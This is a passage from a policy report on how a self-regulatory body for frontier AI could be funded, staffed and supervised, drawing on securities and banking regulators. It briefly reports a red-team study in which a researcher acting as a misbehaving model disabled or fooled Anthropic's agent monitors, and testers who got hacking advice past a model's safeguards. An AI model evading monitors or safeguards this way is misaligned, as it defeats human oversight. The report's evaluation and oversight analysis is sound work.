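Thomas wants to avoid this dependence by charging the companies that provide computing power. They would pass the cost on to their customers, so a startup that rents chips to run an open-weight model would contribute a little, as would a foreign developer that serves Americans from a US data center. The SRO would propose its own budget, and the supervisor would approve it.

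The statute would set the levy's lower and upper bounds as percentages of spending on computing. The lower bound would prevent the industry or a hostile supervisor from underfunding the SRO, and the upper bound would limit the SRO's growth. Thomas does not suggest percentages, but the rate could be very low. If spending subject to the levy were $200 billion a year, a rate of 0.05% would raise the $100 million that Obernolte has in mind for CAISI.

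The electric grid already has a similar arrangement. The grid's SRO collects most of its money through electricity suppliers, which pass the cost on to their customers.

The levy has three difficulties that Thomas does not address:

- **A percentage is not a fixed sum.** If spending on computing fell by half, the minimum would also fall by half, although the models already in use would be no less dangerous. A minimum in dollars, adjusted for inflation, would protect the SRO better.
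- **Some developers are their own suppliers.** Google trains its models in its own data centers, so there is no bill to charge. The law would have to put a price on computing that a company provides to itself, or renting developers would pay and Google would not.
- **Much computing has nothing to do with frontier AI.** A weather service or a drug company may rent the same chips. Charging everyone is simpler, but it makes many customers pay for a risk that they do not create.

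The levy would also dilute developers' influence less than Thomas hopes, because Google and Microsoft are both large computing providers and AI developers. Still, it is a better source of income than dues from a handful of members. It also does not require an SRO, since Congress could give the same levy to a government agency.

### Agencies that already live on fees

Some fee-funded agencies can spend the money they collect only after Congress appropriates it, while others have standing permission to spend it.

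| Body | Main source of money | Does it need a yearly appropriation? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Fees from the companies that it licenses | Yes |
| Food and Drug Administration | Taxes, and fees from makers of drugs and other products | Yes, for both |
| SEC | Fees on securities sales, which offset its appropriation | Yes |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Assessments on the banks that it supervises | No |
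| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Transfers from the Federal Reserve | No |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Fees from listed companies and brokers | No |
| FINRA | Fees from brokerages | No |

Industry fees have not freed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, from relying on Congress for its budget. By law, the commission must recover most of its budget by charging hourly for some of its work and collecting annual fees for the rest, which spares taxpayers that cost. But it can spend only what Congress appropriates, and its money still comes through the annual energy and water bill, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*.

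Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992. Fees now provide nearly half of the agency's budget and have let it hire many more reviewers. Congress must still appropriate the fees, and it must renew the program every five years. Congress also made the drug fees conditional on a minimum level of ordinary funding, so that it could not replace taxpayers' money with the industry's. During a shutdown, the FDA can continue some work with fees left over from earlier years, but it generally cannot accept new applications that require a fee. An AI regulator funded this way would have more money than CAISI, but a long shutdown could still delay its reviews of new models.

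The bank regulators are the clearest evidence against the fourth premise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury Department, writes rules for national banks, examines them and punishes violations. It pays for this work, without an appropriation, from assessments based mainly on each bank's size. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation gets most of its funding from the premiums banks pay for deposit insurance. For decades, Congress has also let these agencies set salaries outside the normal federal scale.

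Thomas claims that Congress has never given a direct regulator the advantages of an SRO. The claim covers four advantages, including industry funding and freedom from the federal pay scale. The Comptroller's office has both, so the claim is correct only if he means all four together, and the appropriations argument depends only on those two. His claim that Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million, his benchmark for a good AI engineer, is stronger. Bank examiners earn more than most federal employees but far less than $1 million.

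### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

In 2010 Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders and other financial companies, even more protection from yearly budget politics. Each quarter, the bureau requests the money it needs from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit. The Federal Reserve earns its own income, so neither taxpayers nor the companies the bureau regulates pay directly.

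Lenders sued, arguing that the Constitution requires Congress to control the bureau's money through appropriations. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2. It held that an appropriation is a law that identifies a source of public money and what an agency may spend it on. Congress need not renew that law each year. A standing levy for a government AI regulator would therefore have a good precedent.

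Events since the ruling show that such funding does little to protect an agency from its political opponents. The bureau does not need an appropriation, but its director must still request the money, and Congress can still lower the limit on it. In February 2025 the acting director, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In July, Congress cut the limit on the bureau's yearly transfers by almost half.

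An SRO would have some protection against the first of these threats, because a private board would propose the budget and send the bills. Under Thomas's plan, however, that budget would need the supervisor's approval, so the legal minimum for the levy would matter most if the supervisor wanted the SRO to fail.

### A private regulator without members

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) falls between an agency and an SRO. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal and people lost faith in the auditing profession's self-regulation. It is a private non-profit corporation that writes auditing standards and inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies. Those firms must register with it, but they are not members and do not elect its board. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules. In 2010, the Supreme Court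 made the members easier to remove but left the PCAOB's funding mechanism unchanged.

Most of the PCAOB's budget comes from the audit firms' clients. Listed companies pay the largest part, in shares that depend on their market value, and brokers pay a smaller part. The audit firms also pay some fees. Thomas's compute levy would similarly charge businesses around the frontier developers as well as the developers themselves. The SEC must approve the PCAOB's budget and main fee every year, which gives it tighter control than it has over FINRA's budget. The PCAOB has also been able to pay far higher salaries than an ordinary agency, including over $600,000 for its chair in recent years.

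The PCAOB may be a better model for frontier AI than FINRA. It has compulsory fees, high pay and a board that the industry does not choose. Its example also weakens the case for self-regulation, because Congress made the fees compulsory and allowed the high pay without letting the industry govern the body.

But the PCAOB was still vulnerable to Congress despite its fee funding. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, ended its main fee and transferred its duties to the SEC, which would have had to pay for the work out of its own appropriation. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that the provision did not qualify for the budget process that lets a bill pass the Senate by a simple majority. It would have needed 60 votes, so Republicans dropped it. An AI regulator could face a similar attempt to abolish it after the first election that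 changed control of Congress.

### What fees leave unsolved

Compulsory fees and compulsory membership both require a statute, so an SRO would need Congress to act at least once. A fee-funded agency would need the same kind of law and would face some of the same opponents, including appropriators who do not want to lose control of the money.

Voluntary fees are available sooner, but a company can stop paying them. SAFA's three founders could give it $100 million next year. If one of them disliked a test result or ran short of cash, it could leave, and the others would have to cover its share or cut the work. A multiyear funding contract would help, though someone would have to be willing to sue a founder to enforce it.

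The supervisor would probably still depend on appropriations. Thomas wants to build it around CAISI, whose small budget would then have to cover all of the supervisor's duties. The SEC also depends on appropriations. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) reports that a partial shutdown ended on February 3, 2026, when Congress passed five overdue funding bills. One of those bills funds the SEC. An SRO's examiners could work through a shutdown, but most new rules would have to wait for the supervisor's staff to return. A well-funded SRO under a supervisor with $10 million a year might also be independent of government in practice, whatever the statute provided.

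One remedy is to give the supervisor part of the levy. Congress would have to exempt that money from the Miscellaneous Receipts Act and let the supervisor spend it without a yearly vote. But a Congress willing to do this could do the same for a regulator that works without an SRO, which undermines the argument that only an SRO can have such funding.

Permanent fees also weaken Congress's control. If Congress does nothing, an agency that depends on appropriations runs out of money, while a body with a permanent levy keeps its income. To restrain that body, both houses would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto. This is the main attraction of fees for people who fear that Congress will neglect AI safety, and the main objection for people who fear an unaccountable regulator.

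Congress could compromise by making the levy expire unless lawmakers voted to renew it. Hoefer's five-year limit for a compulsory SRO would have this effect, and the FDA's fees work in much the same way. But renewal can give companies leverage over the regulator that they fund. Before each vote, the FDA negotiates with drug companies over how fast it will review their products, knowing that it would have to lay off staff if the fees lapsed. AI companies' influence over their regulator's rules would depend on its budget, but also on who sits on its board and who can overrule it.

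## The staff and compute such a body would need

Fees would help an AI regulator only if it could turn them into staff, computing power and access to the models. Between them, the proposals for a supervised SRO would give it seven kinds of work:

| Task | People | Access | Computing power | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests | Security researchers, and engineers who build simulated networks | The model with and without its safeguards | High | Clearances for tests that draw on intelligence |
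| Biological and chemical tests | Biologists, chemists and specialists in getting past safeguards | The model with and without its safeguards | Moderate | Clearances for the most sensitive tests |
| Tests for deception and autonomy | Machine-learning researchers | The model's unedited reasoning, and sometimes its trained parameters | High | Strong protection against theft if the body holds the parameters |
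| Audits of training and internal use | Machine-learning engineers and examiners | Unreleased models, internal records and employees | Low | Work at the developer's offices |
| Incident investigation | Engineers who can start at once | Logs and unedited reasoning | High for short periods | Depends on the incident |
| Drafting rules | Engineers, lawyers and economists | Results of tests and audits | Very low | Some classified briefings |
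| Enforcement | Examiners and lawyers | Company records, backed by legal powers | Very low | Confidential hearings |

Computers can run a test overnight, but people have to interpret the results. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that estimated the cost of CAISI's tasks in May 2026, notes that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was flawed.

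Auditing internal use requires people inside the company, because testing the finished product cannot reveal flaws in the company's internal monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of the nonprofit's researchers spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehavior. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, the equivalent of a model's written reasoning.

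Incidents can overwhelm a small team. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI after the July break-in at Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They got a fuller set of transcripts only after OpenAI invited them back. A regulator with legal powers could demand complete data at the start, but it would need several such teams if two developers had serious incidents in the same month.

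### The size of existing evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff alone. If AISI has over three times as many staff as CAISI, as Transformer reports, CAISI probably has no more than 30 or 40 people. The 34 new positions in the administration's budget request would roughly double CAISI's staff.

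The British government has committed £360 million, or about $480 million, to AISI. That sum must cover several years, because six times CAISI's current funding is at most $90 million a year.

METR is smaller still. Its website listed 25 technical staff in November 2026, not counting its leaders. Its 2025 budget was about $8.2 million, according to Impala's charity database (*MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*).

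These organizations show that a few skilled people can find a great deal. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and METR has studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But neither has a regulator's full workload. For example, neither writes binding rules or punishes anyone, and developers do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their models.

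Two proposals for a larger CAISI give a better idea of the scale. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a "CAISI+" that would test models, research ways to make them more reliable and warn the president directly about urgent threats. Its figures, from mid-2025, are 80 to 150 technical staff, an operating budget of $67 million to $155 million a year, and another $155 million to $275 million in setup costs. Between 40% and 60% of all staff would do technical research, and 25% to 35% would do security work such as attacking the models to find weaknesses.

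The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. A limited version that ran basic tests would cost $26 million, close to the administration's request for 2027. The full version includes $52 million for four areas of work. At about $350,000 per person including overhead, that would pay for roughly 150 people, the upper end of the range for CAISI+.

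Neither plan includes a regulator's examiners and enforcement lawyers. An SRO with 150 technical staff would therefore have to do more work with the same number of people, or leave some testing to outside organizations.

### What a test costs

A single automated test is cheap. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports the cost of letting a model attempt a hacking task. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's hardest tasks cost close to $100. The expense comes from running many tasks and repeating each one, since a model may fail several times before it succeeds.

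AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. In a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

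A regulator that saves money on computing will tend to underestimate how dangerous a model is. When AISI raised its token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, its estimate of the longest cyber task that the best models could reliably complete rose from about two hours to 14 hours. A determined attacker may spend more than the regulator did.

The cost of testing a model can vary widely. Suppose the body gives a model 100 tasks and ten attempts at each. At $10 an attempt, the test costs $10,000. If each attempt needs a billion tokens, and tokens cost as much as in AISI's most expensive runs, an attempt costs up to $1,200 and the test up to $1.2 million. To save money, AISI suggests repeating only the tasks whose results are still uncertain and stopping once an estimate is precise enough.

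### The pay gap

In 2025, the maximum salary on the ordinary federal pay scale for professional staff in Washington was $195,200, less than a fifth of Thomas's $1 million benchmark for a good AI engineer. METR's advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* and FINRA's for a *Lead AI Engineer* show what private organizations outside the AI companies offer.

| Employer | Pay for technical staff |
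|---|---|
| FINRA, lead AI engineer | $111,400 to $242,600 |
| Federal government, top of the ordinary scale | $195,200 |
| AISI, below senior leaders | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000) |
| METR, evaluation staff | $286,000 to $503,000 |
| Thomas's benchmark | About $1 million |

Federal pay limits do not bind FINRA, yet its advertisement for an AI engineer offers about what a federal agency would pay. This weakens the argument that an SRO would pay more than the government. However, the job is to build software for FINRA's own use, which requires less specialized knowledge than testing frontier models. Still, an SRO would pay high salaries only if its board, which includes the companies that fund it, chose to.

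Michael Kratsios said at the July hearing, where he backed more money for CAISI, that government has particular trouble hiring people who can test models because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants an organization that can "recruit high-talented people to come for tours of duty", FedScoop reported. People on short tours bring current knowledge, but many leave soon after learning the job, and some will be thinking about their next employer.

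Existing hiring rules offer some help. Direct hiring lets an agency skip much of the usual competition and fill a post faster, but does not raise the salary. Special scientific and senior-level posts pay more than the ordinary scale, but still less than $250,000. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits, but not from AI companies. CAISI would need authority from Congress to pay salaries near $1 million.

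But people also choose jobs for reasons other than pay. The New York Times reports that many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. METR hires capable researchers for half of Thomas's benchmark or less, although its founder, Barnes, says rising pay at the companies makes recruiting harder. A regulator might need to pay a few senior specialists $1 million a year, while paying most of its technical staff $300,000 to $500,000.

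### A worked budget

At Thomas's benchmark, 150 technical staff would cost $150 million a year. That is 7.5 times the $20 million that the House science committee approved for CAISI, before the body has paid for a single computer. The other costs depend on several assumptions:

| Yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 150 technical staff at $1 million each | $150 million | $150 million |
| Lawyers, policy staff and support, at $350,000 each | $5 million (15 people) | $28 million (80 people) |
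| Computing for tests | $6 million | $40 million |
| Secure facility and other setup costs, spread over five years | $31 million | $55 million |
| **Total** | **$192 million** | **$273 million** |

The low estimate for other staff is based on the Institute for Progress's leanest ratio, one support employee for every ten technical ones. The high estimate is based on the Federation of American Scientists' division of staff, and is more realistic for a body that has to draft rules and argue cases. The setup cost figures also come from the Federation.

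The low figure for computing is what the Institute for Progress would give a fully equipped CAISI. The high figure assumes that the body runs three sets of billion-token tests, at $1.2 million each, on ten models a year, and that it also pays for ten incident investigations as expensive as METR's.

Salaries make the biggest difference. If the same 150 people cost $350,000 each, as the Institute for Progress assumes for CAISI, the total falls by almost $100 million, to between about $95 million and $176 million. Using the low estimate instead of the high one saves $34 million for computing and $24 million for the facility. At $1 million each, hiring 80 technical staff instead of 150 would save $70 million but leave fewer people to investigate incidents and examine companies.

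Obernolte's estimate of close to $100 million a year therefore seems about right for a well-equipped testing office that pays federal salaries, but too low for an SRO that pays all its staff market rates.

The developers could afford either total. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion in development spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If five companies spending that much split the high total equally, each would pay about $55 million, or 1.6% of that annual minimum.

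### Whether 30 days is enough

Hassabis's plan would give the body at most 30 days with a new model before release. That is enough time to run existing tests, because the body can make many attempts at once. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI's specialists needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model despite the safeguards.

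Showing that a model is safe takes longer than finding a flaw in its safeguards, which testers can do in six hours. Even a month without a successful attack does not prove that the safeguards hold. If testers find a serious flaw, there must be time before the planned release for the developer to fix it and for the testers to check the fix.

Some studies would take longer than a month. To learn whether a model gives beginners real help with laboratory work, researchers may have to recruit volunteers and watch them attempt it. A model with an unfamiliar ability may need tests that nobody has written yet. Several companies may also submit models at the same time, since they often release new ones in response to each other.

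The body would therefore have to prepare most of its tests in advance. The Institute for Progress budgets $24.6 million a year for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running the tests. It expects a finished set of tests to last for years, so the people who built it could move to other work. Revising the tests quarterly, as Hassabis proposes, would be safer when models improve quickly, but the body would have to keep its test designers permanently.

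METR argues that periodically assessing a whole company is a much more promising way to find models that act against their developers' wishes than a single test at release. Periodic assessments would also spread the work over the year. The body would already know how a developer trained and monitored its models, so it could spend the last 30 days on what had changed.

The body would also need to keep checking models after their release. AISI lists several changes that may give an existing model new abilities, including web search, further training for a specialized field, and new software for running agents.

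### Testing on the developer's computers

A developer can run the model on its own machines and let testers use it over the internet. METR works largely this way. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts free tokens from them. If an SRO did the same, developers would pay most of its computing bill directly, and the models' trained parameters would stay on the developers' machines.

This arrangement gives the developer some control over the tests. It can limit how many questions testers send per hour, which matters a lot in a 30-day window. METR said OpenAI's "unusually high rate limits" helped it analyze so many transcripts quickly. The developer may also see the questions, which Hassabis wants to keep secret. The body could reduce these problems by paying for the computing itself, with a legal right to as much capacity as it needed and a ban on recording its questions. It would still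 have to trust that customers would get the same model it tested.

Some tests require the model's trained parameters, so the body must run the model on its own hardware. This takes relatively few chips. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas xAI's Colossus data center had 200,000. Protecting the hardware is much harder, because anyone who steals the parameters can run the model without restrictions.

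The Federation recommends a facility with no outside network connection that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. It calls this Security Level 5, a standard from the research organization RAND, and cites experts who believe no AI company or existing data center meets it. Construction would begin 12 to 18 months into its plan, and the center would reach full capacity later. An SRO would therefore have to start with developers' computers or borrow secure ones from the government.

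### Clearances and the national laboratories

The Energy Department's national laboratories have secure computers and nuclear weapons experts. The Federation suggests using the laboratories for classified tests from the start and for extra computing power later. According to Transformer, the department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. If the laboratories and other agencies developed the nuclear, biological and chemical tests, as the Institute for Progress expects, the SRO would need fewer specialists of its own.

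The body would still need some staff with security clearances. Employees of private organizations can hold clearances, but a government agency has to sponsor the organization, and background checks can take months. Thomas notes that foreign nationals cannot get the clearances required for the most sensitive cyber and biological tests. This excludes many AI researchers in the United States from that testing, including some who could do most of the body's other work.

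Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that FINRA has never had to handle national security secrets, because its examinations do not produce them. A body with early access to every frontier model would also become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen was formerly chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

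One proposal would place a small group with security clearances inside the intelligence agencies. The group would tell the body which threats its tests should cover, but would not write the tests. The body would publish unclassified ratings, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and keep the most dangerous details classified. Under the proposal, these categories would be settled before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits.

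This would keep most of the body's work open to staff without clearances, but it would complicate enforcement. A developer could hardly challenge a failed test if its lawyers were not allowed to see the evidence, so the appeals process would also need lawyers and panel members with clearances.

### Borrowed staff and conflicts of interest

Thomas wants the SRO to have permanent staff who answer to its board and become loyal to it, in addition to the employees whom developers would lend to its drafting committees. The nuclear industry's safety body also borrows experts from the companies it inspects.

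An engineer on loan from an AI developer knows current methods, but will return to an employer that decides their promotions, and may own shares in it. The engineer may also learn a competitor's secrets. It would be safer to let borrowed staff advise on how a proposed rule would work in practice, but keep them out of tests of rival models and decisions about penalties.

Nguyen and her colleagues would let companies lend engineers to build shared testing tools, but would pay for the work of deciding what counts as "safe" only with money from outside the industry. Independent institutions would then run the tests. This protects the standards better than Thomas's plan does, though the people writing them would know less about the newest models.

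Hiring people who have left the companies avoids part of the problem. AISI's technology chief used to work at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Their knowledge will become outdated, but no AI company controls their next promotion. In the United States, a past employer can also be a political liability. Transformer reports that this was the case for a former Anthropic researcher whom the White House removed from CAISI in April. A private board could protect its staff from that kind of dismissal.

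Shares are a harder problem, because they make up much of what AI companies pay. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. A strict rule requiring staff to sell their shares would keep them independent, but it could cost a recruit far more than the difference in salary. Federal officials who must sell investments can often postpone the tax on their gains. Employees of a private SRO could not, unless Congress extended that benefit to them.

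Even an evaluator that takes no payment can have a conflict of interest. METR does not accept donations from frontier AI companies' employees, a stricter rule than the one Barnes had earlier described. Yet METR acknowledged that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents affected some decisions in drafting its report on OpenAI, though it stood by its conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about losing invitations.

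Thomas would also rely on people who remain employed by the developers. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who would together form a standing committee that could report new dangers directly to the SRO's board. He takes the idea from a technical committee of the electric grid's SRO. Only an officer licensed by the SRO could sign off on a required safety evaluation.

An officer who approved a false report could lose the license, but one who changed employers could keep it. Thomas compares this with the professional bodies of lawyers and actuaries, whose members have duties beyond what their employers want. The officers would give the SRO informed contacts inside every developer at little cost, but they could not replace its own examiners. Their employers would still pay them and could dismiss them, so the law would also have to protect an officer who refused to sign.

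## What the record of securities self-regulation shows

FINRA already has the compulsory fees, professional examiners and federal supervisor that supporters want for an AI regulator. The combined record of FINRA and its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), is the longest available test of whether such a body protects the public.

### How authority moved to the SEC

The founders of securities self-regulation wanted the government to stay in the background. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, a Cato Institute essay, recounts that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves while the SEC held its powers in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The Maloney Act then applied the same approach to the NASD.

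By the late 1960s the arrangement was in trouble. Brokerages could not process the growing number of trades, and many failed or merged. The New York Stock Exchange still fixed the minimum commissions its members charged. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power. Exchanges now generally needed its approval before changing their rules, which most changes had not required before. The SEC could also rewrite any SRO's rules and review more SRO disciplinary decisions.

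The 2007 merger that created FINRA was meant to reduce duplicate regulation. Many large brokerages belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, so they had to follow two rulebooks and answer to two sets of examiners.

Power over securities self-regulation has long been shifting from private bodies to the federal agency that oversees them, which legal scholars call "federalization". The private body still does much of the daily work, but the agency increasingly sets the rules and reviews the decisions. Frazier expects the same to happen to an AI SRO, because a body that can keep a company's product off the market will attract demands for government control. Each new approval or appeal would then reduce the speed that justified using a private body.

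Recent events fit his account. In 2025, after a federal appeals court cast doubt on FINRA's fast-track expulsion of a firm, the SEC approved a rule that puts certain expulsions on hold while it reviews them. In November 2026 the SEC (2026), citing cost overruns and problems with funding and governance, proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades that the exchanges and FINRA have to maintain. The SEC would pay its own costs with money from Congress, so an important tool of market surveillance would depend on the yearly appropriations that an SRO is supposed to avoid.

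However, a supervisor does not always use its powers. Jennifer Shaw directs the Public Investors Advocate Bar Association, whose members represent investors against brokers. Shaw (2026), in *Testimony Jennifer L Shaw*, cites a 2012 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which found that the SEC had done little or nothing to oversee FINRA's governance and executive pay. The SEC told the GAO that it had not examined conflicts of interest in FINRA's governance.

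Thomas's plan would give the supervisor of an AI SRO more power than the SEC has. AI self-regulation would therefore start roughly where securities regulation was after four decades, and federalization would be less of a surprise. But those powers would protect people only if the supervisor used them.

### The missing odd eighths

The NASD policed dealers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where many of them traded. A dealer there offered to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earned the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

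William Christie and Paul Schultz, in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), compared the best quotes in 1991 for 100 of the most actively traded Nasdaq stocks with those for 100 stocks of similar price and size on the New York and American exchanges. Quotes on the exchanges used all the eighths, but odd eighths such as 1/8 and 3/8 were almost absent for 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, including Apple. Trading activity and the other usual causes of wide spreads did not explain the difference.

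If every dealer in a stock quotes prices only in even eighths of a dollar, the spread cannot fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would lose at least $250, while competition might have cut that loss to $125.

The study suggested collusion without proving it, but the dealers' reaction made an innocent explanation less likely. Newspapers reported the findings in May 1994, and dealers in several leading stocks, including Microsoft, began using odd eighths almost immediately. In a second paper, Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris found that spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half.

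The Justice Department and the SEC then investigated and obtained recordings of traders' telephone calls. The SEC's 1996 report concluded that dealers had followed a pricing convention and pressured those who broke it. The NASD had seen signs of the convention by 1990 but had not looked into it properly. The report also found that the dealers had too much influence over the NASD, which had been lax in enforcing other rules against them.

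The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement, and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. FINRA has now asked the SEC to allow an industry majority again, according to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026), an article on the small news site Bureaucracy Times.

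By 1994 the SEC had held its wider powers for almost 20 years, but it had not exposed the convention. Two professors did, using a database of price quotes. Outsiders would be less likely to expose similar conduct in AI if the SRO kept its evidence confidential, as Google proposes for audit reports.

### Madoff and Stanford

Bernard Madoff's and Allen Stanford's Ponzi schemes, which paid earlier investors with money from later ones, collapsed in the winter of 2008–09. Each man owned a brokerage that the NASD, and later FINRA, had examined for years. FINRA's board appointed a special committee to find out what the examiners had missed, and the committee reported in 2009.

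Stanford's brokerage sold certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. The committee found that between 2003 and 2005 the NASD received credible warnings from at least five sources that the certificates might be fraudulent. NASD staff did not pursue the warnings far enough, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and so within the NASD's authority. Investors eventually lost about $7 billion.

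Madoff's fraud was in his investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to examine. The committee still found that examiners inspecting his brokerage had come across several facts that they should have questioned further. It recommended a specialist fraud unit, better training and a clearer process for passing serious warnings to senior staff.

The SEC, which had authority over both of Madoff's businesses, also failed to uncover his fraud. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. The case is therefore weak evidence for replacing an SRO with an agency.

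It is better evidence against defining an SRO's authority too narrowly. An AI body limited to checks at release would similarly miss internal models. Its staff would also need a duty to pass on warnings about matters outside their remit.

### Brokers who stay in the industry

FINRA publishes brokers' employment and disciplinary records in a database called BrokerCheck. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used it for *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), which covers about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015. Their definition of misconduct included customer complaints that ended in a settlement, penalties from regulators and dismissals over alleged wrongdoing.

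About 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was over 15%. Roughly a third of advisers with a record were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year.

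The figures suggest that FINRA lets many risky people keep working. But a settlement does not prove wrongdoing, since a firm may pay a small sum to get rid of a weak claim. The study also cannot show whether a government regulator would have done better. The study was possible only because FINRA makes the records public. Thomas's licensed safety officers could likewise move from one AI developer to another, so future employers and outside researchers would need a similar record of any false reports the officers had approved.

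### What FINRA can do

Despite these failures, FINRA inspects an industry far too large for a small agency to handle. Its member firms had 634,508 registered representatives at the end of 2024 (InvestmentNews, *FINRA remains under pressure*, 2026). FINRA has a budget of about $1.5 billion (Financial Advisor, *Critics Slam Finra's Industry Tilt At House Hearing*, 2026) and carries out thousands of examinations a year.

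FINRA's computers check hundreds of billions of orders, trades and other market events on a typical day. Because it watches several exchanges at once, FINRA can catch a trader who manipulates a price on one exchange to make money on another.

FINRA's penalties are modest by comparison. It imposed roughly $60 million in fines in 2024, or less than $20,000 per member firm, down from about $90 million the year before. In recent years it has usually expelled fewer than ten firms and barred around 200 people a year. These figures don't measure how well FINRA protects investors, because few expulsions could mean either that firms behave well or that FINRA tolerates too much.

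The SEC probably could not take over this work. Hundreds of employees left the agency in 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*. In fiscal 2025 it brought about 90 enforcement actions against investment advisers and their representatives, whom it regulates directly, down from 130 a year earlier. FINRA's history is good evidence that industry fees can pay for routine inspection on a large scale, but weaker evidence that an SRO will punish its most important members.

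### Too harsh or too lenient

On March 5, 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing on whether FINRA should keep its powers. *House Subcommittee Considers Bill to Fold FINRA into SEC* (Britton, 2026) describes a bill from Lisa McClain, a Michigan Republican, that would transfer FINRA's rulemaking, examinations and enforcement to the SEC. McClain objected that FINRA's staff can end a person's career but are not subject to the transparency laws that apply to federal agencies.

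Brad Sherman, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was undecided, but said that if the SEC took over FINRA's work, it should take over FINRA's income too. When he asked whether anyone present thought fewer people could do the job, nobody raised a hand. Witnesses generally wanted FINRA to remain independent under closer SEC oversight, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026).

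They disagreed about what was wrong with it. Mirko (2026), in *Testimony of A. Valerie Mirko*, spoke as a lawyer who defends brokerages, while Shaw spoke for investors' lawyers. Their main complaints, with those of other critics, point in opposite directions:

| | FINRA is too harsh or unaccountable | FINRA is too lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | A bar on an individual takes effect before the SEC reviews it | Large firms can treat fines as a cost of doing business |
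| Rules | Enforcement cases can set new standards without public comment | FINRA is relaxing the supervision of brokers' outside activities |
| Arbitration of customers' claims | Some arbitrators lack expertise, and punitive damages may need limits | Investors win fewer than 30% of final hearings, and many never get their money |
| Remedies | Put every bar on hold until the SEC has reviewed it | Let the SEC choose the board, and create a fund for unpaid awards |

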